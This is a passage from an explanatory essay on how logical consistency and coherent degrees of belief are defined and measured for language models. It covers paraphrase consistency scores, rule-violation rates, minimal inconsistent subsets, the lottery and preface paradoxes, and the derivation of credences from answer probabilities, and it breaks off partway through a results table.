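Even if the norm applies, it competes with another norm. A chat model has gone through both kinds of training, so a contradiction in its answers may be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of contradictory text. To separate the two, researchers would have to control how contradictory the training text is, and nobody has that control over the web-scale text used to train commercial models. Hofweber and colleagues describe a related experiment in which they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text, and the model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of incoherence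 in the data.

Anyone can still check a model's answers for contradictions, just as two entries in an encyclopedia can contradict each other although the encyclopedia has no beliefs. The argument affects only whether a contradiction shows that the model has reasoned badly, and it is weak for today's chat models because their developers train them to give truthful answers.

### Several consistent fragments

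People contradict themselves across contexts too. In *Logic for equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled believing that the railway tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested that a person may hold several separate bodies of belief, each consistent, and use different ones on different occasions.

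Egan (2021) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that this also explains cases without contradiction. His character Lucille can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Answering either question takes the same information, but she can access it only for the second. BERT showed a similar pattern when a fact seemed present under one wording but absent under another.

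If two fragments are consistent separately but not together, they must disagree about something that both can express. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) gives the relevant theorem for first-order logic. If the union of two theories is inconsistent, some sentence in their shared vocabulary follows from one theory and its negation follows from the other. In Lewis's case, "the tracks and the street are parallel" is such a sentence. A tester could expose the conflict by asking about that sentence in both contexts, provided the speaker draws the conclusion each time.

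Some of the evidence from language models fits this view. Wu and colleagues' irrelevant sentences give no reason for a different answer, so when they change a model's answers, the context may be selecting a different body of information. But when Smolin and Wilder described each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, they predicted the responses no better. Fragments also can't explain why a model gives different answers to an identical prompt, since the context is the same each time. And the shifts in GPT-5's and Grok 4's views may be changes of belief over time rather than switches between beliefs held all along.

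Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments explain nothing. Calling a fragment "active" only means that the person is acting on it, so the theory reduces to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. Once psychologists discover which cues trigger which memories, they no longer need the fragments. The theory also fails to distinguish belief from playing along. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may still talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving.

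Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, reply to a different doubt, about whether fragmented states deserve the name "belief". They accept the word "information" instead, because the question of how a mind organises what it stores remains either way. The same question remains for language models, but this reply doesn't answer Norby's objections. Role-play makes his second objection especially serious, because a model playing a character will affirm a falsehood in that context and nowhere else. If researchers could invent a new fragment for every prompt, no pattern of answers would count as inconsistent. The fragmentation hypothesis becomes testable only if they identify the fragments from some prompts and then predict the answers to others.

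### Why one contradiction doesn't lead to everything

The Rex base plus f entails every sentence, but a model that affirms both "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly" doesn't then affirm that Rex is brown. Explosion depends on the rules of classical logic, and a language model doesn't produce text by applying them. Its training text comes from people, who don't usually draw conclusions about the colour of a dog when they contradict themselves about birds. If a user asks, a model may write out the derivation of "Rex is brown" from the contradiction without affirming on other occasions that Rex is brown.

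A contradiction can still affect later answers, because earlier text in a conversation alters the probabilities of what comes next. Logic alone can't predict which answers will change, because that depends on what the network has learned.

Explosion becomes a problem again if someone copies a model's contradictory answers into a program that reasons by classical logic, or attributes to the model everything its answers entail. Every statement then follows, so researchers who want to compare inconsistent models have to work with the answers themselves, just as an editor repairing an inconsistent knowledge base needs the original list of statements, without their consequences added.

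## How has consistency been defined and scored for language models?

To score a language model's consistency, researchers take a finite list of its answers and decide whether they fit together. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work since 2019 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some authors tailor a definition to their own experiment, and others give none. The survey defines consistency broadly as "using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions when using language".

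That definition combines two properties, behaving the same way each time and not contradicting oneself, and a model can have either without the other. A model that answers a question with the name of a television network and later with "I don't know" has behaved differently without contradicting itself. A model that always asserts p, p→q and ¬q behaves the same way each time, but its assertions contradict each other.

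Usage varies further within each half. The survey lists several types of logical consistency, following a 2022 classification by Jang and colleagues. Negational consistency requires opposite answers to sentences with opposite meanings. Symmetric consistency requires the same answer when two inputs are swapped, and transitive consistency requires a model that accepts X→Y and Y→Z to also accept X→Z. Outside logic, "factual consistency" often means that a summary agrees with the document it summarises.

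### The same question in other words

The best-known score measures paraphrase invariance, which means giving the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a test called ParaRel from the relations that Petroni and colleagues had used. ParaRel has between two and twenty templates per relation, where the earlier test had one, for a total of 328 phrasings of 38 relations, all written or checked by experts. For example, a model should give the same answer to "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___".

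For a subject with n phrasings, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs of phrasings, and the score is

consistency = (pairs that receive the same answer) / (n(n−1)/2).

Suppose a model fills in four phrasings of a statement about *Seinfeld* with NBC, NBC, ABC and NBC. Three of the six possible pairs of answers agree, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. Although three of the four answers are the same, the score is only 0.5 because ABC disagrees with each of the other three.

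If one of n answers differs from the rest, the score drops by 2/n. This is the whole score for a relation with two phrasings but only a tenth of it for a relation with twenty, so scores are hard to compare between relations with different numbers of phrasings.

Two different answers contradict each other only if the relation is functional, meaning that each subject has one object, and the answers refer to different things. Elazar and colleagues therefore computed consistency for 31 functional relations. They scored the other seven, such as sharing a border, the same way but called the result "determinism", because these relations can have several correct answers. Albania, for example, borders both Greece and Kosovo. They also noted that naming a city and then its country as someone's birthplace is not a contradiction, but their score counts the two answers as inconsistent because they are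 not identical.

"Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models" tested seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, all long obsolete. To make the task easier, it limited the models' choices to objects that occur as correct answers for the relation. BERT-large was the most consistent, at 61.1%. It scored 92% on capitals but 44% on ownership. It was more consistent about facts it got right under at least one phrasing (65.2%) than about the rest (48.1%).

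The score does not depend on whether the answers are true. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always predicts a relation's most common object, and it was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. They therefore also reported the share of facts for which a model answers every phrasing correctly. For BERT-large this was 29.5%, compared with 48.1% accuracy on the original templates alone.

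### Should wrong answers be stable?

A consistent knowledge base can be false, so under the formal definition a model can be consistent while always giving the same wrong answer. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) instead want a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong.

Their test first puts an open question q to the model and records its response r. It then asks the same question 20 times in multiple-choice form. Each version offers r, three similar but different answers, and "unsure". The score is

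Cons(q, r) = (versions in which the model chooses r again) / 20.

Averaged separately over correct and wrong responses, this should be high for the correct ones and low for the wrong ones in a good model. To combine the two averages, Zheng, Lapata and Pan multiply each by how often that kind of response occurs, then subtract the result for wrong responses from the result for correct ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and repeats its correct answers 90% of the time and its wrong ones 70% of the time. Its combined score is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.33. If it repeated its wrong answers only 20% of the time, the score would rise to 0.48.

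The reasoning is that a model that has learned a fact concentrates its probability on one answer, while a model that hasn't should spread it over several, so unstable answers are a sign that the model is guessing. But among the 26 models in the study, which date from 2024 or earlier, those that repeated their correct answers most also tended to repeat their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.78 when the prompt contained four worked examples. Larger models repeated their wrong answers more consistently than smaller ones did.

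This score measures how stable a single answer is, but it doesn't distinguish a switch to "unsure" from a switch to a different answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer and then chooses it again in 8 of the 20 versions. If it chooses "unsure" in the other 12, it hasn't contradicted itself, but if it chooses different answers and only one answer can be correct, it has. The score is 0.4 in both cases. That may be fine for someone who wants a warning sign, but someone testing for contradictions has to count the two cases separately.

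### Rules and their conditions

Paraphrase scores compare answers to one question, but comparing answers to different questions requires rules that connect them. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives such rules for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Under one rule, if sentence P entails sentence H and H contradicts sentence Z, then P contradicts Z. A model of the time broke this rule on sentences in which John is on a train to Berlin (P), travelling there (H), and eating lunch in the city (Z).

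The model predicted that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, but not that P contradicts Z. These three predictions are inconsistent whatever the correct labels are, so the tester can use unlabelled sentences.

Li and colleagues define two rates. A rule is broken when the model accepts its condition but not its conclusion.

global violation ρ = (cases with a broken rule) / (all cases)

conditional violation τ = (cases with a broken rule) / (cases where some rule's condition holds)

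The global rate is easy to lower. A model that labelled every pair "neutral" would never meet the condition of the Berlin rule, so it would never break the rule, just as d→m is true whenever Rex is not a dog. The conditional rate leaves out such cases, but it doesn't show how often violations occur overall, so Li and colleagues report both.

Under one rule, if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. In their tests, a version of BERT trained on two large collections of labelled pairs broke this rule in 18.1% of all cases and 59.6% of the cases where it applied, so the rule applied in about 30% of cases. For the rules about three sentences, the rates were 4.5% and 14.8%. An older and weaker type of network did about as well as BERT on both kinds of rule.

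If every rule simply states the correct label for an example, both rates equal the ordinary error rate. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes inaccuracy a special case of inconsistency. It also means that their "inconsistency" includes any disagreement with the tester's rules, even rules the model never affirmed.

### Silence, denial and forced choice

The definition of a broken rule doesn't make clear how to treat a model that accepts the condition but doesn't answer the question about the conclusion. Suppose a tester has ten cases with one rule each, and a model accepts the condition in four. Of those four, it asserts the conclusion in two, leaves it unanswered in one and denies it in one.

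| What counts as breaking a rule | Broken rules | Global violation | Conditional violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| denying the conclusion | 1 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| not asserting the conclusion | 2 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The first row measures whether the model's denials are compatible with its assertions and the rules. The second also measures closure, since it penalises the model for merely failing to draw a consequence. The same answers have twice the inconsistency rate under the second convention, so a reader who sees only "50% inconsistent" can't tell what was measured.

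A test that accepts only "yes" or "no" hides this difference. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added a store of past answers to a question-answering model and defined consistency as 1 − τ. It counts a rule as broken if the system believes the condition but not the conclusion. This wording resembles the second row of the table, but the system labels every sentence true or false, and a footnote explains that "false" means belief in the negation, so not believing a conclusion counts as denying it. In the example, the unanswered conclusion would become either a yes, which gives rates of 0.1 and 0.25, or a no, which gives 0.2 and 0.5. In both cases the two conventions give the same number, and a reader can't tell from it that the model had no view.

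Forcing an answer can also change the denominator. In the example, the model did not accept the condition in six of the ten cases. If it was silent in some of those six, a forced "yes" makes those rules applicable, and the model can then break them.

Forced choice, however, exposes contradictions that a test allowing silence can miss. Take the rules d→m and m→¬f, and a model that asserts that Rex is a dog and that he is a fish but doesn't say whether he is a mammal. If only denials count, the model breaks neither rule, because it hasn't denied the conclusion of the first or accepted the condition of the second. Yet no interpretation makes its two assertions and both rules true. Forcing an answer about m exposes the conflict, since "yes" breaks the second rule and "no" breaks the first. A full set of yes-or-no answers is an interpretation, so a violation rate of zero guarantees that the answers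 and the rules can all be true together. A tester who allows silence has to check that separately.

Kassner and colleagues also differ from Li and colleagues in counting each applicable rule separately, rather than counting a case once however many rules it breaks. If four rules apply to a case and the model breaks one, that case contributes 1 out of 1 to Li and colleagues' rate and 1 out of 4 to Kassner and colleagues' rate. The score also depends on the mix of rules. BeliefBank has 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and 776 rules stating that nothing belongs to two classes at once. If all these rules applied, a model that answered "yes" to everything would satisfy the implications and break the other rules, so its consistency would be about 70%.

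### Definitions that require consequences

Some definitions require closure outright. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, state the goal of their training method with two conditions on the probabilities that a model assigns:

- coherent: if the model assigns high probability to P and to Q, then P and Q are logically compatible;
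- complete: if the model assigns high probability to P, and P implies Q, then it also assigns high probability to Q.

Coherence corresponds to consistency between two sentences, and completeness corresponds to closure under the consequences of a single sentence. "Complete" means something different here than it did for knowledge bases and for derivation procedures. A model that assigns high probability to "Rex is a dog" but neither high nor low probability to "Rex is a dog or a fish" is coherent but not complete.

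The check they carry out in practice is narrower than either condition. Starting from one text, the seed, the model writes further texts that it takes to follow from the seed or contradict it. The check requires that if the seed is marked true, all its implications are marked true and all its contradictions false. It does not compare the generated texts with one another. For example, one of their seeds is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose the model writes "Country music originated in the United States" and "Country music originated in Australia" as contradictions. If the seed is marked false, the check allows both of these to be marked true, and only the probabilities the model gives them can exclude one.

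Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, start from philosophical accounts of knowledge. They say that a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. For the account that equates knowledge with true belief, they define a stronger state, which they call belief⁺. A model believes⁺ p if:

1. it believes p;
2. it believes every q that p implies;
3. it believes no q that implies ¬p.

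The second clause requires closure and the third forbids contradiction. If q implies ¬p, then p implies ¬q, so a model that satisfies the second clause for p believes ¬q. If it also breaks the third clause by believing q, it believes both q and ¬q.

The second clause brings back the problem of logical omniscience. If a model has no view on some remote theorem that follows from p, it doesn't believe⁺ p, even if all its answers about p are correct and compatible. Fierro and colleagues describe a more practical alternative, based on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, that requires only relevant consequences, and only with some probability.

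The clause is also not enough for their leading example, in which they ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. Playing for Inter Miami doesn't imply living in Miami, so a test of this kind needs a background rule about where footballers live, and its result will depend on that rule.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Many of these scores and definitions compare answers two at a time, which Novikova and colleagues found to be the norm. Researchers typically compute a similarity or contradiction score for each pair of outputs and average the results. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, applies an unusually careful version of this comparison within single responses. To count a contradiction, a grader must find two passages about the same thing, under the same conditions,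 that cannot both be true. The pair does not count if the model has withdrawn one of the passages or presented it as an alternative.

But some contradictions do not lie between any two sentences. Let p be "Rex is a dog" and q "Rex is a mammal", and suppose a model asserts p, p→q and ¬q. Every pair is satisfiable:

| Pair | An interpretation that makes both true |
|---|---|
| p and p→q | p true, q true |
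| p and ¬q | p true, q false |
| p→q and ¬q | p false, q false |

Any two of the statements p, p→q and ¬q can be true together, but no interpretation makes all three true, so a pairwise check gives a perfect score to an inconsistent set. A rule-based score would catch the conflict if the tester had listed p→q as a rule, but not if p→q was only one of the model's answers.

Taken literally, the definitions that require a model to believe the consequences of its beliefs also fail to detect this inconsistency. Suppose the model gives high probability to p, p→q, ¬q and whatever follows from any one of them alone, but to nothing else. Any two of these sentences are compatible, so the model is coherent in the sense of Akyürek and colleagues. It is also complete, because their condition covers only what follows from a single sentence. It also believes⁺ p, since neither p→q nor ¬q implies ¬p by itself.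 Their conjunction does imply ¬p, so the definitions would detect the inconsistency if the model also had to believe every conjunction of its beliefs, but the preface paradox gives a reason not to require that.

Checking three claims at a time would still miss some contradictions. Suppose four guests share three hotel rooms, and a model makes six claims, one for each pair of guests, saying that the two sleep in different rooms. The six claims cannot all be true, but any five can, because the two guests named in the sixth can share a room. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a similar idea to prove that for every N ≥ 3 there is an inconsistent set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent. Checking every group of claims is impractical, since 20 claims form more than a million groups.

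Researchers have therefore begun to score whole sets. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) presents a network trained to give a set of sentences a single score. He et al. ask a language model whether the claims in a group can all be true together, and treat its answer as fallible because such judgements get worse as the group grows.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, come closest to the formal definition. They give a model a file of premises and several related questions, and for each question it must say whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it, or leave it unknown. "Entailed" adds the statement to a running set, "contradicted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. A program then tests whether

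premises and commitment₁ and … and commitmentₙ

has a satisfying interpretation. The main score is the share of question sets that pass. It was 0.56 before Salla and colleagues added a procedure for repairing contradictions.

This score doesn't count "unknown" as a claim either way, and it detects contradictions among several answers taken together, but it measures only consistency. A model that answers "unknown" to everything passes whenever the premises are consistent, and a model that overstates what it can prove can also pass. For example, given the original Rex base as premises, a model may wrongly answer that they entail "Rex is brown". The program then adds b to the set, which remains satisfiable. Salla and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside consistency, with a separate score for "unknown".

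The test also depends on how accurately the language model translates its own answers into logical form. A faulty translation can introduce a contradiction that was not in the answers or hide one that was.

Another of their scores, contradiction density, is the share of questions at which a satisfiable set of commitments becomes unsatisfiable. Adding sentences never makes an unsatisfiable set satisfiable, so this can happen only once in a series of questions unless something removes a commitment. A model that contradicts itself once therefore gets the same density as one that does so five times in a series of the same length.

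### How inconsistent is an inconsistent set?

Logicians have developed their own ways of grading inconsistency in knowledge bases. Most use minimal inconsistent subsets, which are groups of sentences that are inconsistent but become consistent if any one sentence is removed. The enlarged Rex base (d, d→m, m→¬f and f) has one such subset, consisting of all four sentences. The set p, p→q and ¬q also has one, consisting of all three. Adding b to either set leaves this subset unchanged, because b plays no part in the conflict.

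The simplest measure counts the minimal inconsistent subsets. *On Minimal Inconsistent Signatures and their Application to Inconsistency Measurement* (Thimm, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also describes a variant that adds up 1/|M| over the minimal inconsistent subsets M, where |M| is the number of sentences in M. A conflict between two sentences counts for 1/2 and a conflict among ten for 1/10, on the view that larger conflicts are less obvious. That seems sensible for language models too, because answering "yes" to both a sentence and its negation is a worse failure than giving ten answers that clash only when all ten are combined.

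*Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (Corea, Grant and Thimm, 2022) compares several measures on the five sentences a, ¬a, b, ¬b∧c∧d and ¬a∨¬b (where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or"). These contain three minimal conflicts: a with ¬a, b with ¬b∧c∧d, and a and b with ¬a∨¬b. The next table shows this example alongside the enlarged Rex base and the four answers about *Seinfeld*. Each answer counts as a separate entry, and the show is assumed to have had one original network.

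| Measure | Rex base plus f | Corea, Grant and Thimm's example | NBC, NBC, ABC, NBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| inconsistent at all? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| minimal inconsistent subsets | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| the same, weighted by 1/size | 1/4 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| sentences involved in some conflict | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| fewest deletions that restore consistency | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The measures rank the examples differently. The *Seinfeld* answers contain more conflicts than the Rex base, but each set needs only one deletion to become consistent. The revision cost reported by Salla and colleagues is a version of the measure in the last row, since it counts the commitments that must change to make the set satisfiable.

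The last column also shows how ParaRel's score relates to these measures. Each disagreeing pair of answers is one minimal inconsistent subset, so the score is one minus the number of such subsets divided by the number of pairs, here 1 − 3/6. Checking pairs is enough for a functional relation because every minimal conflict has exactly two members, but it is not enough in the Rex example.

Dividing by the number of pairs changes how the score behaves. Parisi and Grant (2019), in *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases*, distinguish absolute measures, which give the total amount of inconsistency, from relative ones, which compare that amount with the size of the base. They require an absolute measure to be zero exactly when the base is consistent, and never to fall when the base gains a sentence. Relative measures can't meet the second requirement. If the model answers a fifth *Seinfeld*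 phrasing with NBC, the absolute measure worsens from three conflicts to four, but ParaRel's score, the share of agreeing pairs, improves from 3/6 to 6/10. The number of deletions needed remains one.

Ratios are nevertheless the natural choice for language models. A knowledge base has a definite number of sentences, whereas the number of answers from a model depends on how many questions the tester asks, so a raw count would make any model look worse on a longer test. However, two ratios are comparable only if they come from the same questions and rules. Pairwise scores also fail the first requirement, because they can show no inconsistency for p, p→q and ¬q, which are inconsistent only when all three are taken together.

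Anyone defining a measure must also decide whether constraints can be at fault. Parisi and Grant give two versions of each measure, one that treats constraints like any other sentence and one that attributes inconsistency only to the stored facts. Suppose a database lists two birthplaces for each of eight people, which violates a constraint that each person has only one. Restoring consistency takes eight deletions if the constraint must be kept, but one if the constraint itself can be deleted.

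When a language model's answers conflict with a rule, testers nearly always treat the answers as wrong, since they supply the rules themselves. That is reasonable for the rule that a show has one original network, but less reasonable for a rule that has exceptions, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Kassner and colleagues give such rules weights below 1 when they use them to correct answers, but their consistency score counts every broken rule equally, so a model scores lower for correctly saying that a particular breed has no tail.

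## Can degrees of belief replace yes-or-no consistency?

Most dogs have tails but a few don't, so a person who knows that Rex is a dog can be nearly sure, but not certain, that he has a tail. A yes-or-no answer can't express that difference, but degrees of belief can, because they give each sentence a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). They are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Coherence can replace consistency for most purposes, and it also explains how sensible people can hold beliefs that cannot all be true. But it doesn't determine which sentences a system should assert, so the yes-or-no question remains whenever the system has to answer.

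### Coherent probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three axioms for the probabilities of sentences:

- No sentence has a probability below 0.
- Every tautology has probability 1.
- If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Two rules follow that correspond to familiar rules of logic. Since p and ¬p cannot both be true, the probability of "p or ¬p" is P(p) + P(¬p). And since "p or ¬p" is a tautology,

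P(p) + P(¬p) = 1.

For the other rule, suppose p entails q. There are two ways for q to be true, with p or without it, so P(q) = P(p and q) + P(¬p and q). The first term equals P(p), because q is true whenever p is, and the second term is not negative. Therefore

P(q) ≥ P(p) whenever p entails q.

Someone who is 90% sure that Rex is a dog should be at least 90% sure that he is a dog or a fish.

A probability distribution gives each row of a truth table a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the rows that make it true. A set of probability statements is consistent if at least one distribution satisfies them all. An ordinary interpretation is the special case that puts all the weight on one row, so a finite set of sentences is consistent in the yes-or-no sense exactly when they can all have probability 1 together.

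The enlarged Rex base (d, d→m, m→¬f and f) fails that test, but its sentences can all be fairly probable. In four rows of its truth table, exactly one sentence is false, a different one each time. If each of these rows has a weight of 1/4, every sentence has a probability of 0.75. The sentences cannot all have a probability above 0.75, because at least one of them is false in every row.

Probability statements can also conflict with each other. Thimm (2009), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, gives an example with three statements, which we can read as being about a football match:

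- The probability of rain is 0.5.
- If it rains, the probability that the organisers cancel is 0.5.
- The probability that the organisers cancel is 0.1.

The first two statements give "it rains and the organisers cancel" a probability of 0.25, so the probability of cancellation cannot be only 0.1. Any two of the three statements are compatible, so checking pairs would again miss the conflict. Thimm measures inconsistency by the smallest total change to the numbers that makes the set consistent. Here the smallest change is 0.15, which raises the last number from 0.1 to 0.25.

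### Belief above a threshold

The Lockean thesis is one way to turn degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines it as the view that a person should believe a sentence if and only if their degree of belief in it is above a certain threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins. For each ticket, "this ticket loses" has probability 0.99, so the person believes all 100 of these sentences. They also believe "one of the tickets wins", which has probability 1. These 101 sentences cannot all be true, although their probabilities are coherent. The conflict is hard to detect because any 100 of the sentences can be true together. Raising the threshold doesn't help, since a threshold of 0.999 gives the same result with 2,000 tickets.

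The preface paradox has the same structure. An author believes each claim in a book but also believes that the book contains an error. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and that errors are independent. The probability that all the claims are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. "At least one claim is false" therefore has a probability of about 0.951, and the author believes 301 sentences that cannot all be true.

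Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, responded by giving up the principle that someone who believes p and believes q should also believe "p and q". On his view, the 101 beliefs never combine into one contradictory belief, but a rational person can hold beliefs that are inconsistent with each other.

Other philosophers keep the demand for consistency and deny that a high probability is enough for belief. They think we should believe only that ticket 7 will very probably lose, not that it will lose, because the evidence is merely statistical. This reply works better for the lottery than for the preface, since a careful author has ordinary evidence for each claim. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* treats merely statistical evidence as a separate problem for the thesis.

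Reserving belief for complete certainty would also avoid both paradoxes, but people would then believe or disbelieve almost nothing, as Edgington (1995) points out in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. She argues that degrees of belief explain reasoning and action better than a division into belief, disbelief and neither. Suppose one sailor is virtually certain that there will be no storm, a second thinks this slightly more likely than not, and a third thinks it slightly less likely than not. If belief means thinking something more likely than not, only the first two believe there will be no storm. Yet the first takes the boat out, while the second stays ashore, as the third probably would.

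An opponent could say that the second sailor instead believes there will *probably* be no storm. Edgington replies that people can be uncertain about that too, so degrees of belief are still needed.

Her approach also explains why the principle about "p and q" seems right. Joining two nearly certain sentences adds only a little doubt, but joining hundreds can add a lot. This is the best explanation of the two paradoxes, but a system that has to answer questions still needs a threshold. If it answers "yes" whenever its degree of belief is above 0.95, its answers about the lottery will be inconsistent.

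### How much doubt can a conclusion inherit?

Let u(A) be the improbability of A, that is, 1 − P(A). Suppose the premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail C. Edgington shows how to derive a limit on u(C):

1. If one premise A entails C, then P(C) ≥ P(A), so u(C) ≤ u(A).
2. Joining several premises with "and" turns them into one premise.
3. "A and B" is false when A is false or B is false. The probability of this is at most u(A) + u(B), and lower if both might be false together.
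4. Repeating step 3 for every premise gives u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

She illustrates step 3 with a matchbox of length 1 that holds two matches lengthwise, one 0.9 long and the other 0.8. They must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two sentences have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the result to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966, and adds that the limit cannot be lowered in general. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some probability distribution makes the conclusion's improbability equal to the sum of the premises' improbabilities. The next table applies this result to premises that each have a probability of 0.95.

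| Number of premises | Lowest coherent probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0 |

Suppose a system asserts sentences with a probability of at least 0.95, denies those with a probability of at most 0.05, and is silent about the rest. If it assigns 0.95 to both d and d→m, it can coherently assign 0.90 to m ("Rex is a mammal") and stay silent about it, but it cannot coherently deny m. It can coherently deny a conclusion that follows from premises with a probability of 0.95 each only if there are at least 19 premises.

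This supports the earlier suggestion that closure is too strict a requirement, while compatibility between assertions and denials is about right for short arguments. Silence about a consequence is often reasonable because doubts about the premises add up, but it is unreasonable to deny a consequence of a few confident premises. Doubt doesn't justify silence, however, when a single asserted sentence implies the consequence. A system that asserts "Rex is a dog" should also be at least 95% sure that Rex is a dog or a fish, so if it has no answer, it has failed to draw the inference.

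The same arithmetic limits how small an excusable contradiction can be. If some sentences cannot all be true, their improbabilities (1 minus the probability of each) add up to at least 1, so coherent probabilities can give each sentence 0.95 only if there are at least 20 of them. The enlarged Rex base has four, so the lottery paradox doesn't excuse a system that is 95% sure of each.

Adding up the premises' improbabilities can exaggerate how uncertain a conclusion is. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises p, q, r and s have improbabilities of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, and the conclusion is "p and (q or r)". The sum limits the conclusion's improbability to 9/11, but s is irrelevant, and leaving it out lowers the limit to 5/11. A more precise rule, which Adams and Levine proved in 1975, counts only half the improbability of q and of r, because either would be enough without the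 other. This lowers the limit to 3/11.

### From next-token probabilities to credences

The probability that a language model gives to a sentence as a piece of text can even rank two sentences in the opposite order from their probability of being true. "Rex is a dog or a fish" is at least as likely to be true as "Rex is a dog", because the shorter sentence entails the longer one. But a text is never more likely to begin with the words "Rex is a dog or a fish" than with "Rex is a dog", because every text that begins with the longer string also begins with the shorter one.

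Next-token probabilities also depend on how many other words would fit. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the next word after "A computer is not an". The completed sentence is certainly true, but so are many that end in other nouns.

Hofweber and colleagues therefore ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities of its possible answers. "Yes" alone would give too low a number, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed". They add up the probabilities of all such answers to get as(p), and do the same for "no", "never" and so on to get ds(p). The model might also avoid the question, so they leave out all other answers and define its credence, or degree of belief, as

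cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model agrees with probability 0.56, disagrees with probability 0.14 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice. They exclude answers such as "I am quite sure that p", because whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence should remain a separate question. They apply the definition only to the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so the definition would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

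Hofweber and colleagues deliberately define credence without requiring cr(p) and cr(¬p) to add up to 1. If the definition guaranteed this, no test could show that a model violates it. However, dividing by as(p) + ds(p) ignores how often the model doesn't answer. A model that avoids the question 99% of the time, agrees 0.9% of the time and disagrees 0.1% of the time has a credence of 0.9, the same as a model that always answers and agrees 90% of the time.

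They argue for coherence only in models trained to be truthful, and their argument rests on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. We can measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding up the squares. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in ¬p.

| Credence in p | Credence in ¬p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
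|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair in the second row is more accurate whether or not p is true. Joyce showed that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative like this, so we can know that an incoherent model's credences could be more accurate even if we don't know any of the correct answers.

### Do models' probabilities obey the rules?

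Richardson and colleagues tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They treated each word as either an acceptable or unacceptable continuation, and raised its probability according to how many other words were plausible in the same place. A model passed an example if its probabilities satisfied a rule better than if every word had a 50% chance of being acceptable. The next table gives the percentage of examples that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

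| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive classes | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
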